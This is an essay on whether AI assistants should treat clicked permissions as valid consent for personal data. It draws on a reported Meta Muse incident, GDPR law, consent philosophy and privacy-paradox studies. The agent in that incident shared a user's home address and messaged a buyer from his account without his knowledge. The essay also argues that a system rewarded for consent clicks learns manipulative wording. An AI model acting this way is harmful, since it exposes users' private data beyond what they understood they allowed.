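# Whether AI Systems Should Rely on User Consent When They Handle Personal Data

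## Consent, personal data and what an AI assistant is told to aim at

Consent to the use of personal data is a person's agreement that someone else may collect, use or share information about them. Personal data means information about an identified or identifiable person, including what others infer about them. On websites and in apps, people mostly agree by pressing a button such as "Accept all" or "Allow", and the company keeps a record of it. That recorded act is clicked consent, whatever the person understood or wanted. Consent is valid only if it meets the conditions for making an otherwise wrongful act permissible, as an invitation can for entering someone's home. The difference between clicked and valid consent predates AI agents, which are assistants that take actions for a user, such as browsing, sending messages or buying things. It matters more with agents because they can act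 on a permission within seconds while the user is doing something else.

### A keyboard sale in Toronto

In late September 2026 Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, listed a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace and let Muse, an AI agent, sell it for him. Facebook's owner, Meta, had launched Muse in the United States that month. *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026), an Associated Press story, reports that Muse struck a deal with a buyer, gave him Robb's home address and, when he arrived, sent "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account, all without Robb's knowledge. The buyer told the Guardian that he had come with his wife and daughter, gave up after 20 minutes, and thought throughout that he was writing to Robb, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026).

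Robb told the Guardian that he had entered his address as the pickup location but had never allowed Muse to share it with buyers. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, wrote at the time that it was unclear whether Muse had overstepped its permissions or used ones it already had. By October, Grantham-Philips reported, Robb had learned that the disclosure resulted from "always allow" permissions he had granted when he first gave Muse access to his Marketplace profile, which contained the address. He had assumed that Muse would check with him anyway before sharing the address or accepting an offer.

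Robb's click arguably covered what Muse did, since he had chosen a standing permission and sellers enter a pickup address so that buyers can find the door. But a seller usually gives out the address late, to a buyer he has some impression of, for an hour when he will be at home. Robb also had some reason for his assumption. Meta's launch announcement, *Introducing Muse* (2026), promised that Muse checks with people before sensitive actions "like sending an email or making a purchase", though it did not mention telling a stranger where someone lives.

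For a different item, Muse apparently suggested that Robb would take $100 less than the minimum he had set, and Meta acknowledged the mistake. That error differs from the one with the address because the agent departed from an instruction. With the address, it may have acted within a permission that its user had misunderstood, in which case following instructions more closely would not have helped.

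### What an assistant holds, and where the clicks come in

The most obvious data an assistant handles is the conversation itself. It also handles memory, the details it carries from one conversation to the next. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, memory can draw on past chats, saved details, files and content from connected apps such as Gmail. Users ask ChatGPT to save some of these details, and it derives others from the chat history and revises them over time. Users can open a summary of what it remembers, but the summary may be incomplete.

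Connected accounts greatly widen the range of personal data an assistant can reach. Fox Business' *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent that can send emails* lists email, calendar, payment, health, shopping and smart home apps among those Muse can access. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto told the Associated Press that an agent with access to a credit card gets the whole transaction history almost at once. An assistant can also infer things its user never typed, such as a possible illness from a calendar that shows an appointment at the same clinic every Tuesday.

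People meet requests for agreement at several points along the way:

- **Terms of service.** The newsletter form on the page of TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’*, an article about the Muse case, treats anyone who submits it as confirming that they have read the privacy policy.
- **Cookie banners.** Cookies are small files through which a website recognises a browser. The banner on the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), a press release about data protection reform, has one button for accepting all cookies and another for only the necessary ones. The notice under Meta's launch announcement has readers agree by "clicking or navigating the site".
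- **Permission requests.** OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four standing settings: always ask, allow reading, allow low-risk actions, allow everything. When ChatGPT proposes a particular action, the user may be able to deny it, allow it once or always allow it.
- **Training switches.** These decide whether a company may use conversations to improve its models. OpenAI's is labelled "Improve the model for everyone".

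OpenAI does not offer "always allow" for actions that need additional safety review. Its examples of actions that may need review include sending a message and sharing sensitive personal information, so a message giving out a home address could reasonably require a new request for the user's approval.

Whether OpenAI trains its models on text from a user's email can depend on both the permission to connect Gmail and a training setting that the user may never have opened. OpenAI says that it does not train its general models on data taken directly from a connected Gmail account, unless the user pastes it into a chat or submits it as feedback, or it appears in ChatGPT's response. When the training setting is off, the company does not use such data to improve its models even if it appears in a conversation. Disconnecting Gmail later does not delete existing chats or saved memories.

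Most of these requests follow a model that lawyers call notice and consent, in which the organisation states what it will do with the data and the person agrees or does not. Consent can be opt-in, where the organisation uses the data only if the person agrees, or opt-out, where it uses the data unless the person objects. Muse uses both. People choose which apps to connect, but Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Meta can use queries made to its models unless the user turns this off. Even with an opt-in, the two sides may disagree about whether the person agreed. The columnist Jason Aten reported that Muse had watched notifications on his Mac, including private messages. A Meta spokesperson replied that the feature was "entirely opt-in" and needed two separate settings, but Aten said he had granted neither.

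### What European law asks of consent

The most detailed legal test of consent is in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, in force since 2018. Consent is invalid unless it meets all four of the regulation's conditions. *Consent under GDPR* (2026), a short guide from the European Data Protection Board, explains them with examples.

Consent must be freely given, so the person must have a real choice and be able to refuse or withdraw without suffering for it. A photo-editing app does not meet this requirement if it refuses to edit photos until the user accepts location tracking and targeted advertising. Consent must be specific, so an organisation with several purposes should ask about each, and "improving user experience" is too vague to count as one. It must be informed, so the organisation has to say beforehand who is using the data, which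 data, for what purpose, and that the person can withdraw. It must also be unambiguous, which requires a clear affirmative action. Silence, pre-ticked boxes and scrolling through a page do not qualify, so agreement by "navigating the site" would probably be invalid wherever the GDPR applies. Withdrawing must be as easy as agreeing, and the organisation must be able to prove that the person consented. For sensitive data such as health or religion, the person must consent by an express statement.

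European law hardly applies to a keyboard sale in Toronto, but its conditions for consent are useful for judging one. Robb's choice of "always allow" was a clear act, and he made it freely, since he could have answered the buyers himself. It seems less specific, because it covered both reading his listing and giving out his address. Whether it was informed depends on what "informed" means. The test in the EDPB's guide is what the organisation told the person. Robb's complaint is about what he understood, and the medical standard for consent is stricter on that point.

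Consent is only one of the lawful grounds for using personal data. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *GDPR Article 6* lists six: consent, a contract, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, and legitimate interest, which requires an organisation to weigh its own interest against the person's. *Conditions for Valid Consent*, from Malta's data protection authority (IDPC), warns against treating consent as the best or default ground, because the GDPR does not rank the grounds and the conditions for consent are hard to meet. Inaction is not consent under the GDPR, so a company that trains AI on users' chats unless they opt out needs a different ground.

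European governments want to settle that point in the companies' favour. On 21 October 2026 the member states agreed a negotiating position. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that it would let organisations develop and run AI systems on personal data under legitimate interest, without needing consent. The European Commission had proposed narrowing the definition of personal data, but the member states would leave it unchanged, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. None of this is law yet, and the European Parliament expects to decide its own position in February 2027.

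### Where consent fits among the aims of an AI system

The law sets out when an organisation may use data, but not what an engineer should design the assistant to do. That second question belongs to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want or as they should. A target is what an AI system is built to satisfy or bring about, and a constraint is a condition it must respect while it pursues something else. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, distinguished six possible targets in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). The right-hand column below applies them to the Muse case.

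| Target | What the AI system does | What Robb's "always allow" would amount to |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the user tells it to do | A standing order to proceed without asking |
| Expressed intentions | What the user means it to do | A clue to what he meant, to read alongside the rest |
| Revealed preferences | What the user's behaviour shows they prefer | Evidence that he prefers convenience to control |
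| Informed preferences | What the user would want if rational and informed | Weak evidence, since he misjudged the scope |
| Interests | What is objectively best for the user | Very little |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it | Whatever weight the chosen principles give to his agreement |

Gabriel moves from each target to the next by showing what is wrong with the one before. An AI that aims to follow instructions may take them too literally, as when King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and got it. This matters for Muse because Meta's David Singleton answered other complaints by saying that the agent had repeatedly turned out to be following users' direct instructions, according to IT之家's *Meta AI智能体Muse被指未经许可泄露用户住址，擅自约买家上门交易* (2026), a Chinese report on the affair. Intentions are a better guide, but people can form them on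 bad information, and some people intend harm.

Revealed preferences are attractive because a system can observe them, but many different sets of preferences fit the same behaviour. Robb's press fits a wish to save time and a belief that Muse would check with him regardless equally well. People also choose things that harm them, hold preferences about how others should live, and learn to want less when they have had little. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a later work by Gabriel and colleagues, notes that someone may click on a link without benefiting from it and without the choice reflecting their values.

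Correcting for ignorance gives informed preferences, but the designer then has to guess what the person would have chosen. A well-informed person can also still want something harmful. Interests avoid that problem, but they don't determine what someone is entitled to do. Gabriel points out that stealing may be in a person's interest without being permissible. He settles on values, largely because moral principles can combine a person's own direction with fixed constraints. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that he defines values too vaguely to build on.

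Consent is not on the list. In most rows of the table, the click serves as evidence of something else, such as what Robb meant or what he likes. That misses part of his complaint, because even if Muse had correctly predicted that he would be happy for this buyer to have his address, he could still object that nobody had asked him.

Consent therefore needs to be specified separately, and it makes more sense as a constraint than as a target. A system built to obtain consent would succeed by getting people to press "Allow" as often as possible, using whatever wording worked. Under a constraint, the assistant pursues the sale but may not disclose the address unless Robb has agreed. Gabriel's account of values allows for such a constraint, since he describes rights as marking out things that others may not do to a person, whatever the benefit. He also warns that such limits may be hard to guarantee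 in systems trained to maximise a score. A constraint also needs a test for whether the person has consented, which could be the recorded press of "Allow" or something more demanding.

### An assistant asks for the inbox

For example, a user asks an assistant for the date of a hotel booking. The assistant replies that it needs access to her email account and shows an "Allow" button, which she presses at once. Although she wanted only the date, the permission as worded covers the whole account, which holds ten years of messages, including letters from a clinic and a long quarrel with her brother.

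One answer is that the assistant should honour the user's click. She is an adult who could have refused, and an assistant that second-guesses her replaces her decision with its own guess about what she meant. Asking again also has a drawback. Meta's executives told Axios that people who must approve every small action start approving by reflex, which undermines safety. The opposing answer is that her click doesn't show she understood what she was allowing. Robb reviews technology for a living and still misjudged what "always allow" covered, so it would be odd to expect better of someone looking for a hotel date. On this view, the assistant needs more before it goes beyond the booking, perhaps a narrower request or some sign that she knows what she is opening. Both sides would let it find the hotel, but they disagree about whether it may also read the letters from the clinic.

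## What a click is meant to establish: permission or preference

When the user pressed "Allow" to get her hotel date, she gave the assistant apparent permission to open her email and some evidence of what she wants. Permission and preference usually go together in ordinary life, since someone who invites a friend to dinner both permits the visit and looks forward to it. A system that acts on clicks has to distinguish them, because the same click may be good enough for one purpose and nearly useless for the other.

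### Permission without desire, and desire without permission

Consent as permission changes what other people may do. Heidi Hurd's *The Moral Magic of Consent* (1996) compares it with promising. A promise creates obligations for the person who makes it, while consent creates rights for others. Daniel Solove's *Murky Consent* (2024), an article on privacy law, repeats her example of a trespass that consent turns into a dinner party. The visitor may behave identically in both cases, but a host who invited him can't complain that he is there.

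People can permit what they do not want. *Moral Risk and Communicating Consent* (Bolinger, 2019) gives the example of a host who lets someone he dislikes come to his party. The host would rather the guest stayed at home, but the guest is not trespassing. Similarly, a user may grudgingly give an assistant access to her calendar because it cannot book a dentist appointment otherwise. The assistant then has permission to read the calendar, but it would be wrong to conclude that she likes sharing it.

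An assistant can also satisfy a user's preference without having her permission. Suppose it reads the letters from the clinic without permission, notices that an appointment clashes with the hotel booking, and moves the appointment. The user is delighted, but the assistant had no right to open the letters, even though it predicted her wishes correctly. Gabriel and colleagues' definition of an aligned assistant would allow her to object, because it says the assistant should benefit users "when they ask to be benefitted" (quoted in Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024, *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*).

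Bolinger tests whether permission could depend on what people really want by imagining a world without consent, in which surgery is permissible only if the patient stably and autonomously desires it. Arnold asks Beth for an operation that would probably improve his life. Because people misjudge their own desires, he may find out halfway through that he did not want it, and Beth will then have wronged him and will owe him compensation. If she is careful, she declines, and Arnold goes without the operation. Consent solves this problem by letting Arnold take the risk of being wrong about what he wants. An AI assistant that could act only on its user's true desires would run the same risk as Beth with every task.

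### A state of mind, a signal, or both

Philosophers disagree about what consenting consists of, and what an unread "I agree" can do depends on the answer.

On the mental-state view, which Hurd defends, consent requires a particular state of mind, and morality does not also require observable conduct. A click is then only a report of a decision, and the report can be false. If the hotel user meant to allow only a search for her booking, an assistant that also reads the clinic's letters wrongs her, because she did not consent to that. Hurd also separates wrongdoing from culpability, so a company that reasonably took the click as consent might do wrong without deserving blame. A user who thinks "whatever it says, fine" is a harder case, because she has arguably decided to accept terms she does not know.

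On the communicative view, consent is something a person does towards someone else. The philosopher Kent Hurtig quotes a strong version from John Kleinig, who holds that the moral relation between two people changes only if a communicative act has occurred. Pressing a button marked "Allow" is such an act even if the person skipped the text above it, but that doesn't settle what the person communicated. Robin Bradley Kar and Yu, in *The Contractual Death and Rebirth of Privacy*, propose a method for separating the terms in a privacy policy that bind the customer from boilerplate that does not. A plain request for access to email would be more likely to count as a binding term than a clause deep in the policy.

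On hybrid views, consent requires both a decision and its communication. The hotel user decided on a narrow permission but communicated a wide one, so the assistant may do only what both cover, which is to look for the booking.

Bolinger objects that all these views, as philosophers usually develop them, make consent depend on an intention that nobody else can see. Beth cannot look into Arnold's mind, and a signed form does not prove what he intended, so she is again gambling on whether he has consented. Bolinger's remedy is to treat the signal as enough. If someone says "feel free to borrow my car for the weekend" without really thinking about it, the flatmate who takes the car has permission, because the speaker could easily have kept quiet and should have known how others would understand the words.

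Bolinger limits the remedy with two tests. Under *publicity*, most people in the community must know that the behaviour communicates consent to the act in question. Under *burdens*, people must be able to avoid the behaviour without undue burden. She counts what they would have to give up over a lifetime of avoiding it whenever they do not consent. A signal also fails if the receiver has evidence that undermines it. If a mistake would cause significant harm, mainly to the person taken to have consented, the receiver must seek a stronger signal where one is easy to get.

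The inbox click does rather poorly on these tests. Most people know that "Allow" means agreement, but it is less clear that they know it covers ten years of letters. A user who refuses once loses a hotel date, but if she refused every such request for life, she would lose much of what is useful online. The assistant also has evidence against interpreting her click broadly, because she has told it that she wants one date. It can get a stronger signal in a few seconds by asking for a narrower permission, or by asking again before it opens anything else. So even under a theory designed to let people rely on signals, the assistant may open the booking but probably not the letters.

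Munindar Singh's *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (2022) applies this dispute to software agents. Singh finds that the mental-state view cannot explain how a private thought gives someone else permission, and that the communicative view cannot explain how to treat mistakes. Rather than choose between the two views, Singh asks whether consent is valid under each of three standards borrowed from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. The right-hand column applies the standards to the inbox.

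| Standard | What Singh requires | The press of "Allow" for the inbox |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Others can observe the consent, and nobody coerced it | Met: the system logged the press, and she could have refused |
| Subjective | The person is mentally fit, pays attention, intends to consent, and has true and complete beliefs | Doubtful: she pressed at once and was thinking about a hotel |
| Practical | The rules allow it, and the one who asks neither dominates nor misleads the person | Depends on whether the assistant needed the whole account, as it said |

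An assistant can check a log to see whether consent meets the objective standard, but it has to guess whether consent meets the subjective one. The practical standard depends partly on the assistant's own conduct, since the assistant or its developer knows whether searching one folder would have been enough. That makes honesty in asking the easiest of Singh's criteria to build in. Singh does not say what an agent should do when consent passes one standard and fails another, as usually happens when a user clicks without reading.

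### What a system learns when clicks count as success

Making consent an AI system's target creates a problem. Suppose, for example, that 300 of every 1,000 users would agree to a request if they understood it. A developer rewards the system for each recorded agreement and lets it vary the request's wording, timing and layout.

| Request | Clicks from the 300 who would agree | Clicks from the 700 who would not | Total clicks | Share of clicks from people who would agree |
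|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 270 | 70 | 340 | 79% |
| Pushy | 295 | 600 | 895 | 33% |

Training favours the pushy request because it gets more than twice the reward. This can happen without anyone intending to deceive users, since the reward counts clicks and doesn't measure what people understood. The clicks also lose their value as evidence. Before any click, there was a 30% chance that a random user would agree on reflection. A click on the plain request raises that chance to 79%, while a click on the pushy one raises it only to 33%. Bolinger defines a signal's strength as how much it should change an observer's confidence, and frequent false signals weaken it. Because the system has learned to produce clicks from people who would not agree on reflection, its developer can no longer tell which users meant to agree.

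The figures are invented, but lawyers have described both parts of the mechanism. Brett Frischmann, writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (2019), argues that click-to-agree interfaces nudge people to behave automatically, like simple machines. If he is right, each easy click helps train people to make the next one. The IEEE Computer Society, summarising an article on automated consent, warned that AI systems in social settings can draw personal information out of people in unexpected and even manipulative ways. An assistant that talks with its user has many more ways to ask than a banner does.

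Making consent a constraint looks like the way out. An assistant rewarded for finding the hotel date or selling the keyboard gains nothing from collecting permissions that it has no use for, which is a real improvement. But the pressure returns wherever a permission helps with the task. Let *v* be the score the assistant expects if the user agrees, *w* the score it can reach without her agreement, and *p* the probability that a given way of asking gets a yes. Its expected score is then

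*w* + *p*(*v* − *w*).

Whenever *v* is larger than *w*, the assistant does best with the wording that maximizes *p*, which is also the wording a system rewarded for clicks would choose.

Under the GDPR, consent is a constraint on how companies use personal data, and more people accepted cookies after the regulation came in. Solove argues that they were clicking to make the cookie banner go away, not consenting more. He adds that a documented click may embolden a company to do more with the data than it would have dared to do if the person had said nothing.

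The constraint therefore has to cover how the assistant asks as well as whether it has an answer. One approach is to use a fixed dialogue that states the scope and offers refusal on equal terms, though the assistant can still choose when to ask and persuade the user beforehand. Another is to give the assistant the same score for a yes as for a no, so that *p* no longer affects the total. This removes its incentive to persuade but also its incentive to ask, so the developer must separately require it to ask. Neither approach makes a click valid, but both remove much of the incentive to extract one.

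### The case for honouring the click

The best argument against second-guessing a user's click is that people may decide how much they want to know. Chomanski and Lauwaert (2023) take this argument from medical ethics in *Online consent*. A committed Jehovah's Witness tells his doctor to do everything possible and asks not to hear whether that includes a blood transfusion. He is uninformed by choice, and it is hard to see how he could later call a transfusion an assault. They argue that a web user who sees a link to the cookie policy, ignores it and presses "I accept" has made a similar choice, which others should respect.

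That choice is often sensible. Reading takes time, and a decision can be reasonable overall if the person stopped reading when it was no longer worth continuing. People buy books at airports without studying the reviews. Chomanski and Lauwaert cite a 2008 estimate that reading all the privacy policies people agree to would cost more than $780 billion in lost productive time. They also answer the complaint that people give away control when they agree to terms they haven't read. Employees sign away control over much of their working day, and landlords over their flats, yet few people deny that signing such contracts is an exercise of autonomy.

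If the user doesn't decide, someone else must. A system allowed to reinterpret "yes" might later reinterpret "no" as well. Solove, who thinks most privacy consent is a fiction, still holds that autonomy requires some freedom to choose badly. Some people want to trade their data for a discount, and some want an app to track their location.

Relying on clicks also makes an assistant predictable. There is a long debate in contract law over whether to look for agreement in people's minds or in their observable acts. The scholar Brian Bix, whom Solove discusses, prefers acts because relying on people's minds could throw modern commerce into chaos. Wayne Barnes's *Defending Form Contract Consent* describes the existing American "duty to read" doctrine, under which consumers fully consent to all terms when they sign or click. Once a user learns such a rule, she can plan around it and change a setting,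 which would be harder if the assistant relied on its private estimate of her wishes.

The record also supports accountability. Robb could trace the disclosure of his address to "always allow" permissions because Muse worked from settings. If it had instead acted on a prediction that he wouldn't mind, he would have had much less to inspect or correct.

These are strong reasons for honouring a refusal without argument, and for honouring agreement to what a request plainly describes. They weaken as the click covers more than the person had in mind. Chomanski and Lauwaert defend consent only against the charge that it is uninformed. They set aside whether users are free and competent enough to give it, and they accept that weightier reasons can override the right not to know. In a variant of their medical case, the patient does not realise that a transfusion is likely and has made clear how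 much his faith matters to him, and they find his consent suspect. Robb is more like this patient than the one who asked not to be told, because he misunderstood "always allow" and had not declined to hear the details.

Bolinger's rule about serious mistakes also answers the worry about reinterpreting "no". It justifies treating a doubtful yes as a no, but not the reverse. An assistant that doubts a yes leaves the user where she was, with one more question to answer, while one that treats a doubtful no as a yes may do something it cannot undo.

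### Murky consent

Solove's own proposal is to stop asking whether a click is consent or not. Most privacy consent, he argues, lies somewhere between full agreement and none, and efforts to make it more rigorous mainly give companies a better-looking document. The law should call it murky consent and let it support only a weak licence. Four duties come with the licence:

- The company must ask in a way that suits the risk, and without trickery.
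- It may not use the data in ways that thwart people's reasonable expectations.
- It must put their interests before its own.
- It may not expose them or society to unreasonable risk.

The inbox case is simple under the duty about expectations. Someone who gives an AI system access to her email to find a hotel date reasonably expects it to search for the booking, so her click covers that and little else. Robb's case depends on whether it was reasonable to expect Muse to ask first. Solove means expectations that common social norms support, so a private hope would not be enough. But Meta had told the public that Muse checks before sensitive actions, which makes Robb's expectation look reasonable.

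The proposal has a drawback for anyone who must build a system on it. Solove wants companies to feel that using data under murky consent is like walking through a minefield, and he leaves the hard cases to regulators. A company can respond to that uncertainty by taking less data, but an agent in the middle of a task needs to know whether to open the next message. A workable default is probably for the agent to do what a reasonable user would expect from the request, and to ask again before doing more.

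Solove is less convincing on paternalism. He says that the duty about risk does not cover choices that are merely disadvantageous, since reasonable people play the lottery. But elsewhere he says that murky consent should be invalid if it is a bad deal. These standards conflict, because a lottery ticket is a bad deal that the first standard allows. The first standard is narrower and more consistent with his defence of free choice.

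### Consent as a free pass

In *Consent as a Free Pass*, Elettra Bietti (2020) thinks the problem is more fundamental than users' lack of knowledge. Her central example is a schoolboy, Bill, who gives his snack to John. If John threatens to have him beaten, Bill has arguably not consented. If they are friends, Bill's consent makes the sharing legitimate. In the intermediate case, John has bullied Bill so often that Bill hands over the snack even though he is free to refuse this time. Bietti says that Bill consents in this case, but that his consent does not justify what John does.

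She thinks that ticking "I have read and agree" is closer to the bullying than to the friendship. For consent to change what is permissible, the right must be one that a person can give up, the consent must not seriously harm others, and objectionable imbalances of power must not shape the choice. She argues that online platforms fail all three conditions. The click then works as a free pass that shields the company from complaints and makes users responsible for outcomes that nobody could reasonably have chosen.

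Bietti answers the charge of paternalism with the philosopher Thomas Scanlon's account of when it seems justified for the law to restrict people's choices for their own good. The choice must expose people to serious loss, and having the choice must do little to protect them. Losing it must take away little self-expression. And the mistake must be so common that the law does not single out any group as incompetent. Bietti believes that standard privacy terms meet these conditions, and few people would feel diminished if they could no longer accept a tracking clause.

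Bietti's argument is stronger against a legal system that relies on clicks than against any particular click. She says she is questioning notice and consent as a default practice, not the validity of individual instances. An assistant with an "Allow" in its log therefore can't conclude from her article that the user's consent is invalid. Chomanski and Lauwaert's employment example also challenges her condition about power, since employers usually have more power than the people they hire. Bietti could reply that labour law limits what an employee can sign away, and that she wants similar limits for data. With such limits, a yes to an ordinary request would be a stronger justification for using the data, because a careless yes could do less harm.

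### Preferences and the standards of a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) disputes the assumption that aligning an AI system with a person means satisfying that person's preferences. If clicks give only weak permission, a designer may be tempted to rely on this assumption and treat them instead as data about what people want.

Their criticism is partly about how systems learn preferences from choices. A common model, Boltzmann rationality, assumes that people usually pick what is best for them but make random errors. The probability of a choice *c* is proportional to exp(β × the expected utility of *c*), where a higher β means fewer errors. Suppose a user values refusing 2 units more than accepting, but the effort of refusing on a particular banner subtracts 3 units. Accepting is now better by 1 unit, and with β = 1 she accepts about 73%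 of the time. A system that leaves out the effort will infer that she prefers to share her data.

A better model could include the effort, so this error is not a reason to abandon the approach. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' larger objection is that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that these preferences change over time and between settings. A woman may want her sister, but not her employer, to know about a diagnosis, so no single preference for sharing describes her.

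Someone who defends relying on preferences can reply that people also prefer to be asked, and that a good model of their preferences would include this. The system would still weigh that preference against others. If being asked is worth 5 units to a user and the assistant expects secretly reading her letters to bring her 6, then on this view it should read them. If she has a right to be asked, the larger expected benefit does not take that right away.

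Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems follow standards suited to their social role instead of preferences, and that everyone with a stake in those standards negotiate and agree on them. The standard for a general assistant is the ideal of a good assistant. This gives "Allow" a more definite meaning, since a good human assistant who has permission to look up a booking does not read the medical post on the way. It also moves consent from the single click to the rules behind it, although most users will have had no part in making them.

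Clatterbuck and colleagues note that professional bodies set rules for how lawyers must act for their clients, while a personal assistant's duties come from the client or from a negotiation between the two. If AI assistants are more like lawyers, some limits would hold whatever the user clicked. If they are more like personal assistants, the standard for their conduct depends largely on the user's instructions, and the assistant still has to work out what she agreed to.

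## Whether people's privacy behaviour shows what they want

A designer who infers what people want from their clicks is trusting revealed preferences over stated ones. People often say in surveys that they care a great deal about their personal data, then hand it over for a small discount or for nothing. Researchers call this gap the privacy paradox. An assistant that learned only from behaviour would infer that most people hardly mind who sees their data, but survey answers alone would lead it to infer that nearly everyone minds.

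### A shopping bot in Berlin

*E-privacy in 2nd Generation E-Commerce* (Spiekermann, Grossklags and Berendt, 2001) describes one of the first experiments on the gap between what people say about privacy and what they do. In December 2000, 206 volunteers, nearly all of them students, shopped online for a camera or a winter jacket with the help of a talking sales assistant. Before shopping, they answered a questionnaire about privacy and signed a privacy statement. One version of the statement described the sponsor only as a reputable European company and listed the volunteers' rights under EU law. The other warned that the data would go to an anonymous organisation for unknown uses.

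In the shop, an animated bot called Luci had 56 multiple-choice questions for them and recommended products based on their answers. Some questions were about zoom lenses, while others were deliberately out of place, such as how photogenic or conceited the shopper was. Every question had a "no answer" button. Before the questions began, shoppers saw a page where they could enter their home address, with one button to save it and another to continue without it. The page gave no reason for the request.

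The analysis covers 171 people, who answered about 86% of the questions. The version of the privacy statement did not significantly affect how much they revealed in the dialogue. In a pre-test, raters had judged about a third of the camera questions to be rather illegitimate. A shopper who answered 86% of the questions and skipped only illegitimate ones would still have answered more than half of those. The researchers classed 50 shoppers as "privacy fundamentalists" because they objected to most kinds of disclosure, but this group answered only ten percentage points fewer questions than the least concerned group.

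What shoppers had said about privacy predicted their response to the address page, a plain request with two clear buttons, much better than it predicted their behaviour while chatting with Luci. Spiekermann and colleagues were surprised that any fundamentalists left an address, and 13 of the 50 did. But 27 of the 42 least concerned shoppers left one, about two and a half times the rate. Current AI assistants mostly collect information as Luci did, during a helpful conversation, so what users reveal to them is probably weak evidence of how much they care about privacy.

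The shoppers had a reason to answer, because the experimenters had told them that the product search would not work properly without truthful answers. Most of the shoppers later said they liked the bot's style. Someone who values privacy can also tell a camera shop how strong a zoom she wants without contradicting herself.

Patricia Norberg, Daniel Horne and David Horne ran a tighter test in 2007, in the article that established the name "privacy paradox". Kokolakis (2015) describes it in *Privacy attitudes and privacy behaviour*. The researchers asked students whether they would disclose specific pieces of information. Several weeks later, a market researcher asked the students for the same kind of information, and they gave significantly more than they had said they would. In a second study with the same design, students' perception of risk affected what they said they would disclose, but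 the researchers found no support for their hypothesis that trust would affect what students actually disclosed.

This result is harder to explain away than the Berlin one because what people said and what they did concerned the same information. It also shows that people can be wrong about their future choices. If an assistant asked a user in advance what she would share and relied on her answer, it might predict her behaviour badly, but that would not make her answer a worse guide to what she wants.

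Later work both supports and challenges the early findings. Kokolakis reviewed 51 articles and found several studies of social networks in which people's concern about privacy had little to do with how much they posted. Other studies found young people using false names, restricting who could see their profiles and deleting tags. A system that counts only how often someone presses "Allow" would miss these efforts, just as it would miss that a user who agreed to give an app their birthday had entered a false one.

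### Putting a price on privacy

If people had settled preferences about their data, researchers should be able to measure the price they put on it, but the measured prices vary widely. Kokolakis reports an auction in which participants asked on average for $57.56 to reveal their age and $74.06 to reveal their weight, and another experiment in which internet users valued their browsing history at about €7. Most people would probably say that a browsing history reveals more than an age. The comparison proves little because the experiments involved different people, but other researchers have varied the conditions within a single experiment.

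In *What Is Privacy Worth?*, Acquisti, John and Loewenstein (2013) offered gift cards to 349 women at a shopping mall near Pittsburgh as thanks for completing a survey. The researchers would link purchases made with a $12 card to the shopper's name, but not purchases made with a $10 card. A shopper should take the $10 card if anonymity is worth more than $2 to her, and otherwise the $12 card. The researchers assigned shoppers to groups at random, so about the same share of each group should have chosen the $10 card.

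| How the shopper met the choice | Ended with the anonymous $10 card |
|---|---|
| Received the anonymous card first and could swap it | 37 of 71 (52%) |
| Chose between the cards, anonymous card described first | 35 of 83 (42%) |
| Chose between the cards, identified card described first | 16 of 60 (27%) |
| Received the identified card first and could swap it | 6 of 62 (10%) |

Swapping took a few seconds, since both bins of cards were within reach. The shoppers also understood the offer. In a separate group, where the $12 card was the anonymous one, nearly 96% took it.

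If receiving a card can only make someone keener to keep it, then about 48% of these shoppers would have given up anonymity for $2 whichever card they received first, and 10% would have chosen anonymity either way. The other 42% would have kept whichever card they received. An AI assistant can observe each user's choice from only one of these starting positions. If it starts with access to her calendar and lets her turn that off, she is like the shoppers who received the identified card, and leaving the access on is weak evidence that she wants it. Turning it off is stronger evidence, because she has to act and may lose a useful feature.

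Cofone (2026) reports in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* that people in this research demanded 5.47 times as much to give up protection as they would pay to obtain it, compared with a typical ratio of 2.92 for other goods. Acquisti and colleagues suggest that the difference could reinforce itself, because people who feel they have little privacy value it less and accept offers for their data more readily, which leaves them feeling they have even less.

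The effect of the order in which the researchers described the cards (42% against 27%) narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but a much larger experiment has since found that order matters. *The Digital Privacy Paradox* (Athey, Catalini and Tucker, 2017) studied students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who were choosing a digital wallet, an app for holding digital currency. The order in which the wallets appeared meant that some took slightly more effort to reach, and this changed how much privacy students chose, often against their stated preferences. Reassuring but irrelevant information about privacy protection also made them less likely to avoid surveillance. A journal later published the study, with the same main conclusions, as *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (Athey, Catalini and colleagues, 2026).

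The same researchers offered one group of students a free pizza if they disclosed the email addresses of three friends. An overwhelming majority took the pizza, according to the World Economic Forum's *Would you give up your friend's privacy for pizza?* (2017). The addresses belonged to the friends, so the result shows little about what the students wanted for their own data, although commentators often cite it as proof that people will sell their privacy for almost nothing. The wallet results are better evidence about the students' own privacy, and in that experiment students with strong privacy preferences behaved essentially like everyone else.

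People's privacy choices may be inconsistent with one another. Tomaino, Wertenbroch and Walters argued in 2023 that consumers' preferences for privacy are intransitive, meaning that someone can prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C. Suppose that a user would rather have a $5 voucher than keep her location private, and would rather keep it private than have a weather app, but would rather have the weather app than the voucher. No single value for her location is consistent with all three choices, so an assistant that learned a value from two of them would get the third wrong.

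### Five explanations and what an assistant could learn under each

Researchers have explained the paradox in at least five ways. Different explanations can be true of different people, or of one person on different days, but they have very different implications for a system that learns from clicks.

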